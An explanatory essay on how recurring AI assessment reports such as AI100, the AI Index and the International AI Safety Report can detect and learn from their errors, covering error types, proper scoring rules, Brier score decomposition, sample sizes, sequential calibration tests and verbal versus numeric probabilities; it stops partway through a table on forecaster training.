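# How recurring assessments of advanced AI can learn from their own errors

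## What recurring AI assessments are and what it means for them to learn

Recurring AI assessments are reports that the same body publishes at intervals on what artificial intelligence can do, how people use it and what harm it might cause. Governments, companies and journalists use them to find out the current state of the technology. Some appear every five years, others every year or every few months. All the reports on one subject from one body, or under one mandate, make up an *assessment series*, and each report is an *edition*. A series has an advantage over a single report because the writers of the next edition can check what the last one got wrong. They don't have to do this, and doing it properly takes preparation that has to start with the earlier edition.

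The series with the longest planned run is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), Horvitz recalled that many of the panel's questions were too hard to deal with all at once. So he proposed a hundred-year programme in which a standing committee with rotating membership recruits a new study panel every five years. Stanford University agreed to host it. The first report came out in September 2016, the second (*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*) in 2021, and the third in November 2026.

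The project soon added a yearly companion, the AI Index. Barbara Grosz, who chaired AI100's first standing committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired its first study panel, described the Index in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) as a way to follow activity, technical progress and social impact between the big studies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) now runs the Index. On the page for *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), its editors describe their job as collecting and presenting data. The State of AI Report, by contrast, is written by an investor. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) says he has invested in AI companies since 2013. He makes predictions every year and later grades them.

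Governments became involved after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. The UK government (2024) published an interim version in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations has a separate 40-member body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has a three-year term and must report every year (Minkara, 2026). It released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026.

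Narrower publications also come in series. Forecasting panels ask experts questions about the future in repeated rounds, and Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such panels, on forecasts for their 2026 edition. Think tanks rate AI companies on safety. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers one ranking that is published twice a year. Some AI developers publish risk reports on how dangerous they judge their own models to be.

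| Series | Who issues it | Since | How often | Forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Stanford-based standing committee, with a new panel each time | 2016 | Every five years | Yes, in prose; the first edition looked 15 years ahead |
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | 2017 | Yearly | Mainly data on the present and past |
| State of AI Report | Benaich, an investor | 2018 | Yearly | Yes, with grades afterwards |
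| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under Bengio, with a UK-hosted secretariat | 2024 (interim), 2025 (full) | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yes; the 2026 edition has forecasts and scenarios to 2030 |
| UN scientific panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2026 | Yearly | Covers trends and "trajectories" |
| Expert forecasting panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Monthly rounds at launch | Yes; forecasts are the whole product |
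| Company safety ratings, such as the AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a think tank | 2024 | About twice a year | No; grades for current practice |
| AI developers' risk reports | The companies themselves, Anthropic among them | 2025 | Every few months, or with a new model | Partly; they judge what harm a model could do |

### Five kinds of error

An assessment series without forecasts can still be wrong in many ways. The unit to check is the *claim*, a single statement that later evidence could show to be right or wrong. For example, "The best AI systems answer about 26% of the questions in this exam" is a good claim, but "AI will change everything" is too vague to check.

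The most obvious kind of error is a false statement about the present. In an update between yearly editions, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave the best AI systems a *time horizon* of over two hours, meaning that they could complete tasks that take skilled humans that long at a stated success rate, here 50%. A few months later, the 2026 edition reported that AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) could "reliably" complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. The two figures are consistent, presumably because "reliably" means a much higher success rate than 50%. But if a hurried writer merged them and told a minister that agents reliably complete two-hour tasks, the claim would be false, and anyone with the original data could catch it the same day.

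A failed forecast takes longer to catch, and sometimes nobody can catch it. According to Grosz and Stone, the first AI100 report projected that self-driving transport may "soon be commonplace". If "soon" meant within five years, the forecast failed, because self-driving cars were not commonplace in 2021. But "soon" could also have meant within the 15 years that the whole report looked ahead, and that period hasn't ended. Under either reading, the word "may" leaves room to deny that the forecast was wrong. The forecast has no means of *resolution*, which is deciding, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether a forecast came true. The rule needs a date and something to count, such as the share of urban trips taken in driverless cars.

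When a measurement is faulty, every assessment that reports the result repeats the error, even if it copies the number correctly. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used AI tests that found invalid questions in all of them, from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K. Test questions can also leak into a system's training data. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Models' output matched the benchmark's text word for word by up to 35%, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests, a sign that the models had memorised some of it.

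An assessment can also err by *omission*. The first AI100 panel focused on life in North American cities, and Grosz and Stone acknowledge that this left military uses of AI outside the study. They expected later panels to cover the subject. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that, ten years later, the third panel included military AI among its 12 main findings, as a force in active conflicts. A reader could check every claim in the 2016 report, find them all correct, and still miss this gap. Finding it requires comparing the topics the report covered with those that turned out to matter.

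The hardest kind of error to identify is a *framing* that hid what mattered. Framing is the choice of questions, categories and comparisons through which a report presents its subject. The 2016 panel framed AI as a set of specialised technologies, each built for one application, and sorted them into eight areas of city life such as transport, healthcare and education. Two years later, Grosz and Stone defended this framing, arguing that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms and that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". This was a reasonable description of the systems of that time, but the categories left no obvious place for one system that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters. Such systems are now the entire subject of the International AI Safety Report.

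A bad framing affects chapters that are already written, so a panel can't fix it by adding a chapter, as it could with an omission. For example, a healthcare chapter about purpose-built medical software looks wrong throughout once patients are asking a chatbot about their health. The claim that a framing was bad is also easier to dispute. The 2016 panel wanted to replace ideas from films with a realistic picture, and someone could reasonably argue that this was the right way to serve readers in 2016, whatever came later.

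### From an error to a better report

Finding an error is only part of learning from it. Suppose the January 2025 edition of an assessment said that "AI agents will remain unreliable at everyday computer work this year". One test of such work is OSWorld, which gives agents tasks on real computer operating systems. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), success on it rose from 12% to about 66%, and agents still failed roughly one attempt in three. The assessment's writers could claim they were right because a third of attempts failed, and their critics could claim they missed the biggest change of the year. Neither side would learn anything from that argument. To learn from the prediction, its writers have to complete six steps, and the process can break off at any of them.

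1. *Record the claim.* Someone rewrites the sentence so that it can fail: "80% probability that the best published OSWorld score on 31 December 2025 is below 50%". They then file it, with its date, where nobody can quietly alter it. The series breaks off here if the vague sentence is all that survives. Horvitz's plan for AI100 included a public archive of reports and deliberations, which helps, but somebody still has to dig the claims out of the prose. Numbers need their conditions recorded as well. A chart description on Stanford HAI's page for the 2026 Index has the same OSWorld rise starting from about 5% in 2024, where the report has 12%. Both may be right, for different months.

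2. *Resolve it.* On the date, someone applies the rule. The score was about 66%, so the forecast was wrong. This step fails if there's no rule, if nobody runs the test any more, or if the only people allowed to decide are the ones who made the forecast.

3. *Score it.* Forecasters who give 80% probabilities *should* be wrong one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. Scoring means putting many forecasts together into one measure of accuracy and comparing it with a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule such as "the trend continues". A series with four checkable forecasts per edition won't get far here. Nor will one whose authors remember only their hits.

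4. *Find the cause.* Perhaps the authors had bad luck. Perhaps they overlooked new training methods, or trusted a test that developers had learned to game. "AI moved faster than we expected" is a restatement of the miss, and a series that stops there has no idea what to fix. The announcement of a November 2026 talk by Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the third AI100 panel, on the page for Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), at least puts the right sort of question: why did the field's own insiders underestimate what larger models would do?

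5. *Change the method.* If the authors had ignored the trend, they might now begin every forecast from it and argue for each departure. The risk is that the diagnosis ends up in an internal memo, and the next team works as the last one did.

6. *Tell the reader.* The next edition prints the old claim, the outcome and the change of method. Authors can skip this and still improve their work. But then an official who relies on the January 2025 edition never hears that part of it failed, and nobody outside can judge how far to trust the new one.

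These steps suit forecasts best. Resolving a false statement about the present can be as simple as looking up the source, and resolving a faulty measurement may mean removing the broken questions and recomputing the score. Omissions and framings are harder to handle this way because nobody can write a rule in advance for a topic they haven't thought of, so a later reviewer has to argue that the omission or framing was an error.

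One partial help is the *standing question*, which every edition must answer and which is worded the same way each time. AI100 has 12 of them. Brown University (2021) quotes Peter Stone, by then chair of the standing committee, as expecting future panels to return to the 2021 questions every five years. Because the wording is fixed, readers can compare answers across editions and see what changed. But fixed wording also preserves the old framing, including whatever it obscures, so a series that relies on standing questions also needs a way to add new ones.

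### Why a yearly report on AI is a hard case

AI changes faster than most fields with regular assessments, where last year's edition is still roughly usable. In the foreword to the October 2025 update, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes in months and sometimes weeks. The time horizon of the leading systems had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The full edition of February 2026 drew on evidence from before December 2025, so it was about two months behind when it came out, and readers may still be using it a year later. A claim that was correct when written can therefore be wrong by the time somebody acts on it. Anyone who checks old editions needs the evidence cut-off for each claim to distinguish claims that became outdated from those that were mistaken from the start.

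Some claims in the same reports resolve too slowly. The 2026 edition's scenarios run to 2030, and the first AI100 report was titled "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030". Authors who make only such long-range forecasts will write several more editions before they learn whether their method works. They also need some claims that can be checked within a year, even if those claims are dull.

The tests cause a second difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 subjects, models from early 2024 scored under 5%, and by August 2025 the best scored about 26%. Scores that keep climbing eventually reach *saturation*, where the top results are too high for the test to distinguish between systems. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who chair the AI Index, warn in the 2026 edition that this is happening across the field. Editors then switch to a harder test, and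 a reader who sees 60% in one edition and 40% in the next can't tell whether AI got worse or the test got harder. Stanford HAI also reports that developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and datasets, so editors may lack the data to accurately continue a chart from an earlier edition.

The people and sponsors behind these assessments also change. AI100 deliberately appoints a new study panel for each report. The terms of all 40 members of the UN panel end in February 2029, which leaves time for perhaps three annual reports. The second International AI Safety Report had new lead writers, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the report's secretariat only until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. The institute that hosts the secretariat changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute about two weeks after the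 first full edition, according to a note on Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*.

Such changes matter most when the scope changes too. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. That may well have been a sensible division of labour, but the report now has no chapter where its writers would naturally check the 2025 edition's claims about copyright.

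Turnover does have one advantage, which is that new authors have no reputation staked on the old claims and can mark them wrong without embarrassment. But they can do this only if the previous team wrote the claims clearly enough for an outsider to judge.

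## When an error can be detected: the theory

The rewritten OSWorld forecast, "80% probability that the best published OSWorld score on 31 December 2025 is below 50%", could fail because it had five parts: an event (someone publishes a score), a date, a threshold, a source for the answer and a probability. The date and the threshold prevent disputes over words such as "soon" and "unreliable". The probability replaces words such as "likely", which different readers take to mean very different numbers.

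A claim should name the page or dataset that will decide it, which is easy to forget, and a fallback in case that source disappears. Stanford HAI has given two starting figures for OSWorld, 5% and 12%, and the outcome of some bets would have depended on which one was used. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. It also reports error rates of 1–5% for one set of questions that an automated search tool resolved.

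Even with all five parts in place, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Detecting error in forecasts between those values requires applying a scoring rule to a group of them.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to grade rain forecasts in a way that forecasters couldn't play. Under the grading systems of his day, he complained, a forecaster could end up letting the system do the forecasting. His proposal, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), became the *Brier score*. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier added up the squares for "rain"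 and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2. His figures appear below at half their printed size.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but writes down *p*. She expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this line as their whole proof in *Foresight Arena*. The last term doesn't depend on what she writes, and the squared gap is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 70% and writes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. Writing 90% raises that to 0.25, and writing 100% raises it to 0.30.

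Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. Many sensible-looking rules lack it. One example is scoring the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. Our forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.42 if she honestly writes 70%, but only 0.30 if she writes 100%, so she does better by pretending to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a close relative of this rule also fails, despite its intuitive appeal. Counting the share of correct yes-or-no calls fails too, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

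The *logarithmic score* is the other common choice. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is again lowest at p = q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0% and 100%. Suppose one report gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A report that gave the event 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts could offset. That severity suits claims about disasters, but it also means that one wrongly resolved claim can outweigh years of good forecasts. Paleka and colleagues show that, because of such mistakes, forecasters can score better by keeping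 their probabilities away from the extremes, whatever they believe. They recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is only part of what a Brier score measures. Suppose an assessment made 20 claims, ten at 70% and ten at 20%, with these results:

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Average Brier score |
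|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 0.290 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| All | 20 | 6 | 0.195 |

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

*Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. Six of the 20 claims came true, or 30%, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so lower is better. The gaps here are 20 and 10 percentage points, and the average of 0.2² and 0.1² is 0.025. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and does not refer here to deciding whether a claim came true. The two groups came true 50% and 10% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 30%, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. Combining the three terms gives 0.21 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.195, as in the table.

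*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives a simpler way to read the parts. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which those forecasts came true changes "70%" to 50% and "20%" to 10%, and improves the score from 0.195 to 0.17. This improvement of 0.025 is the reliability term. The resolution is 0.04, the difference between 0.17 and 0.21, the score for saying 30% every time.

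The two faults need different repairs. Authors can fix poor reliability with arithmetic. If events they gave a 70% chance have happened only half the time, they can lower such probabilities in the next edition. Zhu and Ebert, two weather scientists, point out that no such correction improves resolution. If authors give the same probability to events that happen and events that don't, they need to learn more about the subject.

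*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also notes that forecasters can easily achieve good calibration if their forecasts don't have to be informative. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the "10%" forecasts came true. But the second forecast is much more useful and has a better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

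### Why a score needs a baseline

On these 20 claims, a score of 0.195 barely beats saying 30% every time. On questions where the event happens only 5% of the time, someone who knew only that rate could score 0.0475 by saying 5% every time. An edition can therefore score better than the last one just by asking easier questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases.

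The usual remedy is to compare each score with the score of a *baseline forecast* on the same questions. One common measure is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the baseline's. In the example, it is 1 − 0.195/0.21, or about 7%.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a forecast. Siegert argues that the baseline should be whatever easy forecast people would use if the one being tested weren't available. He tested seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. Measured against the period's general spread of temperatures, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 K. Measured against a baseline that used the previous summer's temperature, their resolution fell to 0.043 K, so this simple baseline accounted for nearly half of the apparent achievement. AI test scores rise much faster than European summers warm,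 so a report should be tested against a baseline in which the trend continues, because beating "no change" shows very little.

Somebody also has to write down the baseline beforehand. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored about 0.10, against 0.21 for saying 30% every time. But nobody knew in advance that the right constant was 30%. Saying 20% every time, based on past weather, would have scored 0.22. The difference is small here, but someone who picks the baseline after the results are in can make it as strong or as weak as they like.

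### How many claims it takes

Suppose a report calls events 70% likely and they happen half the time. This is a serious error, but it is hard to detect from one edition with ten such claims. Five out of ten coming true would be only weak evidence of the error, because five or fewer would come true about 15% of the time even if the report were perfectly calibrated.

A standard formula for the number of cases appears in *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two choices go into it. Here the test should raise a false alarm against a calibrated report only 5% of the time, counting errors in both directions, and should catch the real error 80% of the time. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84:

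n ≥ [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.2]² ≈ 43.5.

Detecting the error therefore takes 44 independent claims, or 49 with a correction that NIST describes for small samples. At ten claims a year, this would take more than four years. If the events actually happen 60% of the time, the same formula gives 172 claims, or about 17 years.

Errors take longer to detect when the outcomes of claims share a cause. Many claims in one edition may depend on whether a single new training method works, just as many forecasts for 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, an example from Paleka and colleagues. If every pair of claims in an edition has a correlation of 0.2, ten claims carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones. The four years needed for detection then become more than twelve. Spreading claims across unrelated subjects helps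 much more than adding claims of the same kind, since even 50 claims with that correlation would count as fewer than five independent ones.

Showing that a report beats a good baseline takes even longer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. They assume near-even odds and forecasts that typically differ from the baseline by 15 percentage points. At ten claims a year, detecting the 0.02 advantage would take about 35 years, and detecting the 0.01 advantage about 140.

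Testing after every edition and announcing a problem as soon as one appears raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one to occur. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), common tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had actual rates of up to 15% when the analyst could choose when to stop testing.

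In their alternative, a sceptic starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the report at the odds its probabilities imply. If she thinks the "70%" claims are really 50%, she multiplies her money by 0.5/0.7 each time one comes true and by 0.5/0.3 each time one doesn't. She has about 2.4 units after ten claims if five are true, and about 46 after 44 claims if 22 are true. If the report is calibrated, she can't expect to gain, and her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often she checks. This simple version needs claims that resolve one after another. The method also needs more data than a single test on a date fixed in advance.

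Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, extended the idea to calibration. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied it to inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failed in episodes, as when one family of models was overconfident in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. A test over the whole period can miss such episodes, because a run of forecasts that are too low can cancel out a run that are too high. An AI report that was too cautious for two years and too bold for the next two would look well calibrated on average, so the results for each edition need to stay visible.

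### Disasters that haven't happened

These methods work poorly for the claims that matter most. Suppose one report puts the yearly probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the lower figure and 60% on the higher one, so ten such years would favour the lower figure by only about three to two. They would barely help to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

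An average Brier score also gives rare events little weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the rest, scores about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance but is moderately good at the even-odds questions, gets a better score of about 0.10.

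Authors can get some evidence from early indicators, which are events that would probably have to come before the disaster. Authors who fear large cyberattacks by AI agents could forecast how many exercises in a fixed set of simulated break-ins an agent will complete by a given date. This tests only the earlier steps of their argument, because they could be right about every exercise and still be wrong that real attacks would follow. They should therefore also say beforehand how much each result would change their estimate of the probability of such attacks, for example from 1% a year to 3%. Readers can then notice if agents complete the exercises and the estimate doesn't change.

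*Conditional forecasts* test the later steps. The authors might write, "If an agent completes the whole set by the end of 2027, there is a 30% probability of a confirmed attack of this kind causing over $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028." If no agent does, the claim is void. The authors still get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, provided that only the condition, and not the damage, determines whether the claim is scored. But void claims provide no evidence about the forecast's accuracy, so if the conditions come true a quarter of the time, the authors have to write about 176 claims to get 44 that can be scored.

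Comparing two conditional forecasts is risky as well. A report might give a 30% probability of serious harm if governments pass a law and 10% if they don't. The difference doesn't mean the law causes harm, because governments may be more likely to pass it when the danger is already greater.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a report gives a 60% probability that criminals will exploit a flaw in AI coding tools within a year. Developers read the report and repair the flaw, and no attack occurs. The claim scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.16 it would have scored after an attack, because developers acted on the report. Forecasts can also change outcomes in business. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions earlier marketing research on forecasts that influence which products companies develop.

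A conditional forecast solves part of this. The authors can write "60% if fewer than half of the ten most used tools have a repair by June", and separately forecast whether the repairs will come. If enough developers act, the warning is void and counts neither for nor against the authors. If only some act, attacks on the unrepaired tools would still support the warning, and a year without such attacks would count against it.

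The condition has to be in the original text. Anyone can excuse a failed prediction of disaster by saying "our warning worked", so the claim deserves belief only if the authors named the preventive action beforehand and someone can show that people took it.

### Choosing claims after the outcome

People tend to judge forecasters by a few dramatic events. Journalists celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

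Lerch and colleagues showed what this habit does to good forecasters by simulating 10,000 random outcomes and comparing two sets of forecasts. The ideal forecasts made the best possible use of the available information. The "extremist" forecasts were the same ones with a large constant added to each. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecasts and 6.96 for the extremist ones. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecasts had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

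Forecasters who exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe score best when nobody counts false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who know they will be evaluated only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate, since they aren't penalized for it when no catastrophe occurs. Some specialists still evaluate forecasts this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent studies that judged forecasts only when an extreme event occurred.

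A reviewer may select claims by subject, or by the probability that the report gave them, but not by what happened. A fair sample would include every claim about cyberattacks, for example, rather than only those about attacks that occurred. If extremes matter most, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to the extreme part of the scale but still count the cases where nothing extreme happened. In their simulation, these scores restored the ideal forecasts to first place.

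Reviewers of old AI reports face a subtler version of this problem. Those reports rarely list their claims, so someone has to extract them years later, already knowing the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues examined question sets that researchers had generated from news articles after the event. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On one of these sets, even weak classifiers used such clues to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A reviewer can reduce the bias by having people who don't know the outcomes extract the claims, though such people will be hard to find for famous events in AI. It is much easier to settle the list of claims on the day of publication.

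Deadlines can bias the sample as well. "An AI system will do X by 2030" can come true in 2027, but it can't fail until 2030. If a reviewer in 2028 scores only the claims that have resolved, the sample will include the claims of this kind that came true early but none of those that will fail. Such claims should stay out of the average until their deadlines, even if the answer is already known.

### Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

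Even when a forecast is clearly wrong, the size of the error doesn't show what to fix. Most forecasts combine an assumption about the inputs with a model of how those inputs affect the result. Suppose a report forecasts that an AI test score will rise from 40% to 50%, because it assumes computing power will double twice and its model adds five points for each doubling. The score instead reaches 66%, which is 16 points above the forecast.

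To divide up the miss, assessors rerun the old model with the real input. If computing power in fact doubled four times, the model gives 60%. Ten points of the miss therefore came from the assumption about computing power, and six from the model or from something it left out. Climate researchers do the same with old projections when emissions differed from what the modellers assumed. Better forecasts of investment would help correct the assumption about computing power, and a better account of how systems improve would help correct the model.

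The check can also find errors in forecasts that came true. If computing power had doubled only once and the score had still reached 50%, as forecast, the old model with the real input would give 45%, so two five-point errors would have cancelled out. Assessors who examine only missed forecasts would not find either error.

This requires the authors to have published the model and its inputs separately. The reviewer must also leave the model unchanged, because adjusting the "five points" after seeing the result can make the model's share of the error disappear.

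### Does scoring favour trivial questions?

A series that scores its claims may drift towards questions that are easy to score, such as whether a benchmark score will pass 50% by December, and away from questions without a clear answer, such as whether AI is weakening democracy. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, gives reason to worry about this. In its creators' breakdown of 6,402 questions, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, about half followed a few templates and were included because the data was available from a single database of armed conflicts.

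Comparing forecasts with a baseline removes part of the incentive to choose easy questions, because the baseline also gets obvious answers right and the authors gain nothing by asking. They could still choose questions that are hard but unimportant. To prevent this, someone else should choose the claims, starting from the report's main conclusions and asking what people would observe within a year or two if each one were wrong. For example, "AI is weakening democracy" might yield a claim about how many election authorities will report AI-made forgeries that forced a public correction. That claim could turn out to be false, although it covers only a small part of the original worry.

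Some conclusions will yield no testable claim, and the report should list them as untested next to the score. Readers can then see that, say, nine of its twelve main findings are untested, however well the other three scored.

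## Experiments on wording, training and accountability

A scoring rule can grade authors' probabilities, but it can't make readers understand them, improve the authors' forecasting, or make authors more willing to admit mistakes. Psychologists have studied these problems separately, mostly with volunteers who forecast political events a few months ahead.

### Words and numbers

In *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock lists the ranges of probability that common phrases cover. "A real possibility" covers 22% to 89%, and "it could happen" covers 2% to 56%.

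The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent this with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed from the official definitions even when they could consult those definitions.

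Budescu, Por and colleagues then ran the test on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These readers were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better, but a table of definitions at the front of a report evidently isn't enough.

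Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC let authors print a narrower range when their data justify one, such as "likely (65%–75%)" where the default is 60–85%. Without that freedom, a word hides differences that would affect a score. Suppose an author believes an event has a 70% chance, and the report calls it "likely" in the IPCC's sense. A reviewer who scores the word at the middle of its range, 83%, adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the author's expected Brier score. That is almost as large as the 0.02 advantage over a baseline, which takes about 350 forecasts to detect.

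Replacing a probability with a phrase loses useful information only if authors can tell a 70% chance from an 83% one. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded each forecast to match categories of verbal phrases, including the phrases recommended to US intelligence analysts, and scored the forecasts again. Rounding consistently made them less accurate, so the fine distinctions had contained information. The loss wasn't confined to short-term questions, but even a "long" question in that tournament ran for only about a year. Nobody has shown that an expert can usefully separate 70% from 83% for an event in 2035.

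Decision makers can read too much into words as well as numbers, although officials have often resisted numbers for fear of this. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The drafters meant odds of roughly three to one against. Kennedy went ahead, and the invasion failed. Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which one of the officers involved, General Gray, still regretted in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

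*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the officials' worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to produce the estimates themselves, asking them for numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the weakest forecasters. So there is a good case for printing numbers and for training the people who supply them.

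Old reports that expressed probabilities only in words can still be scored to some extent. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a method in which readers estimate the probability that each vague forecast implies, and researchers score those estimates. Judging by how the IPCC's readers behaved, the estimates will probably be too close to 50%, and the score will partly reflect how readers interpreted the forecasts.

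### What an hour of training did

The best evidence on training comes from the same tournament, which the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. One of the five university-based groups that competed, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Excluding those who traded in prediction markets, 1,593 volunteers started the first year and 943 the second. They gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

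Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. In the second year Mellers and colleagues also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called *superforecasters*, into teams of their own. The table gives average Brier scores for that year, by when people made the forecast. (The tournament's scores, like Brier's own, appear at half their printed size.)

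| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
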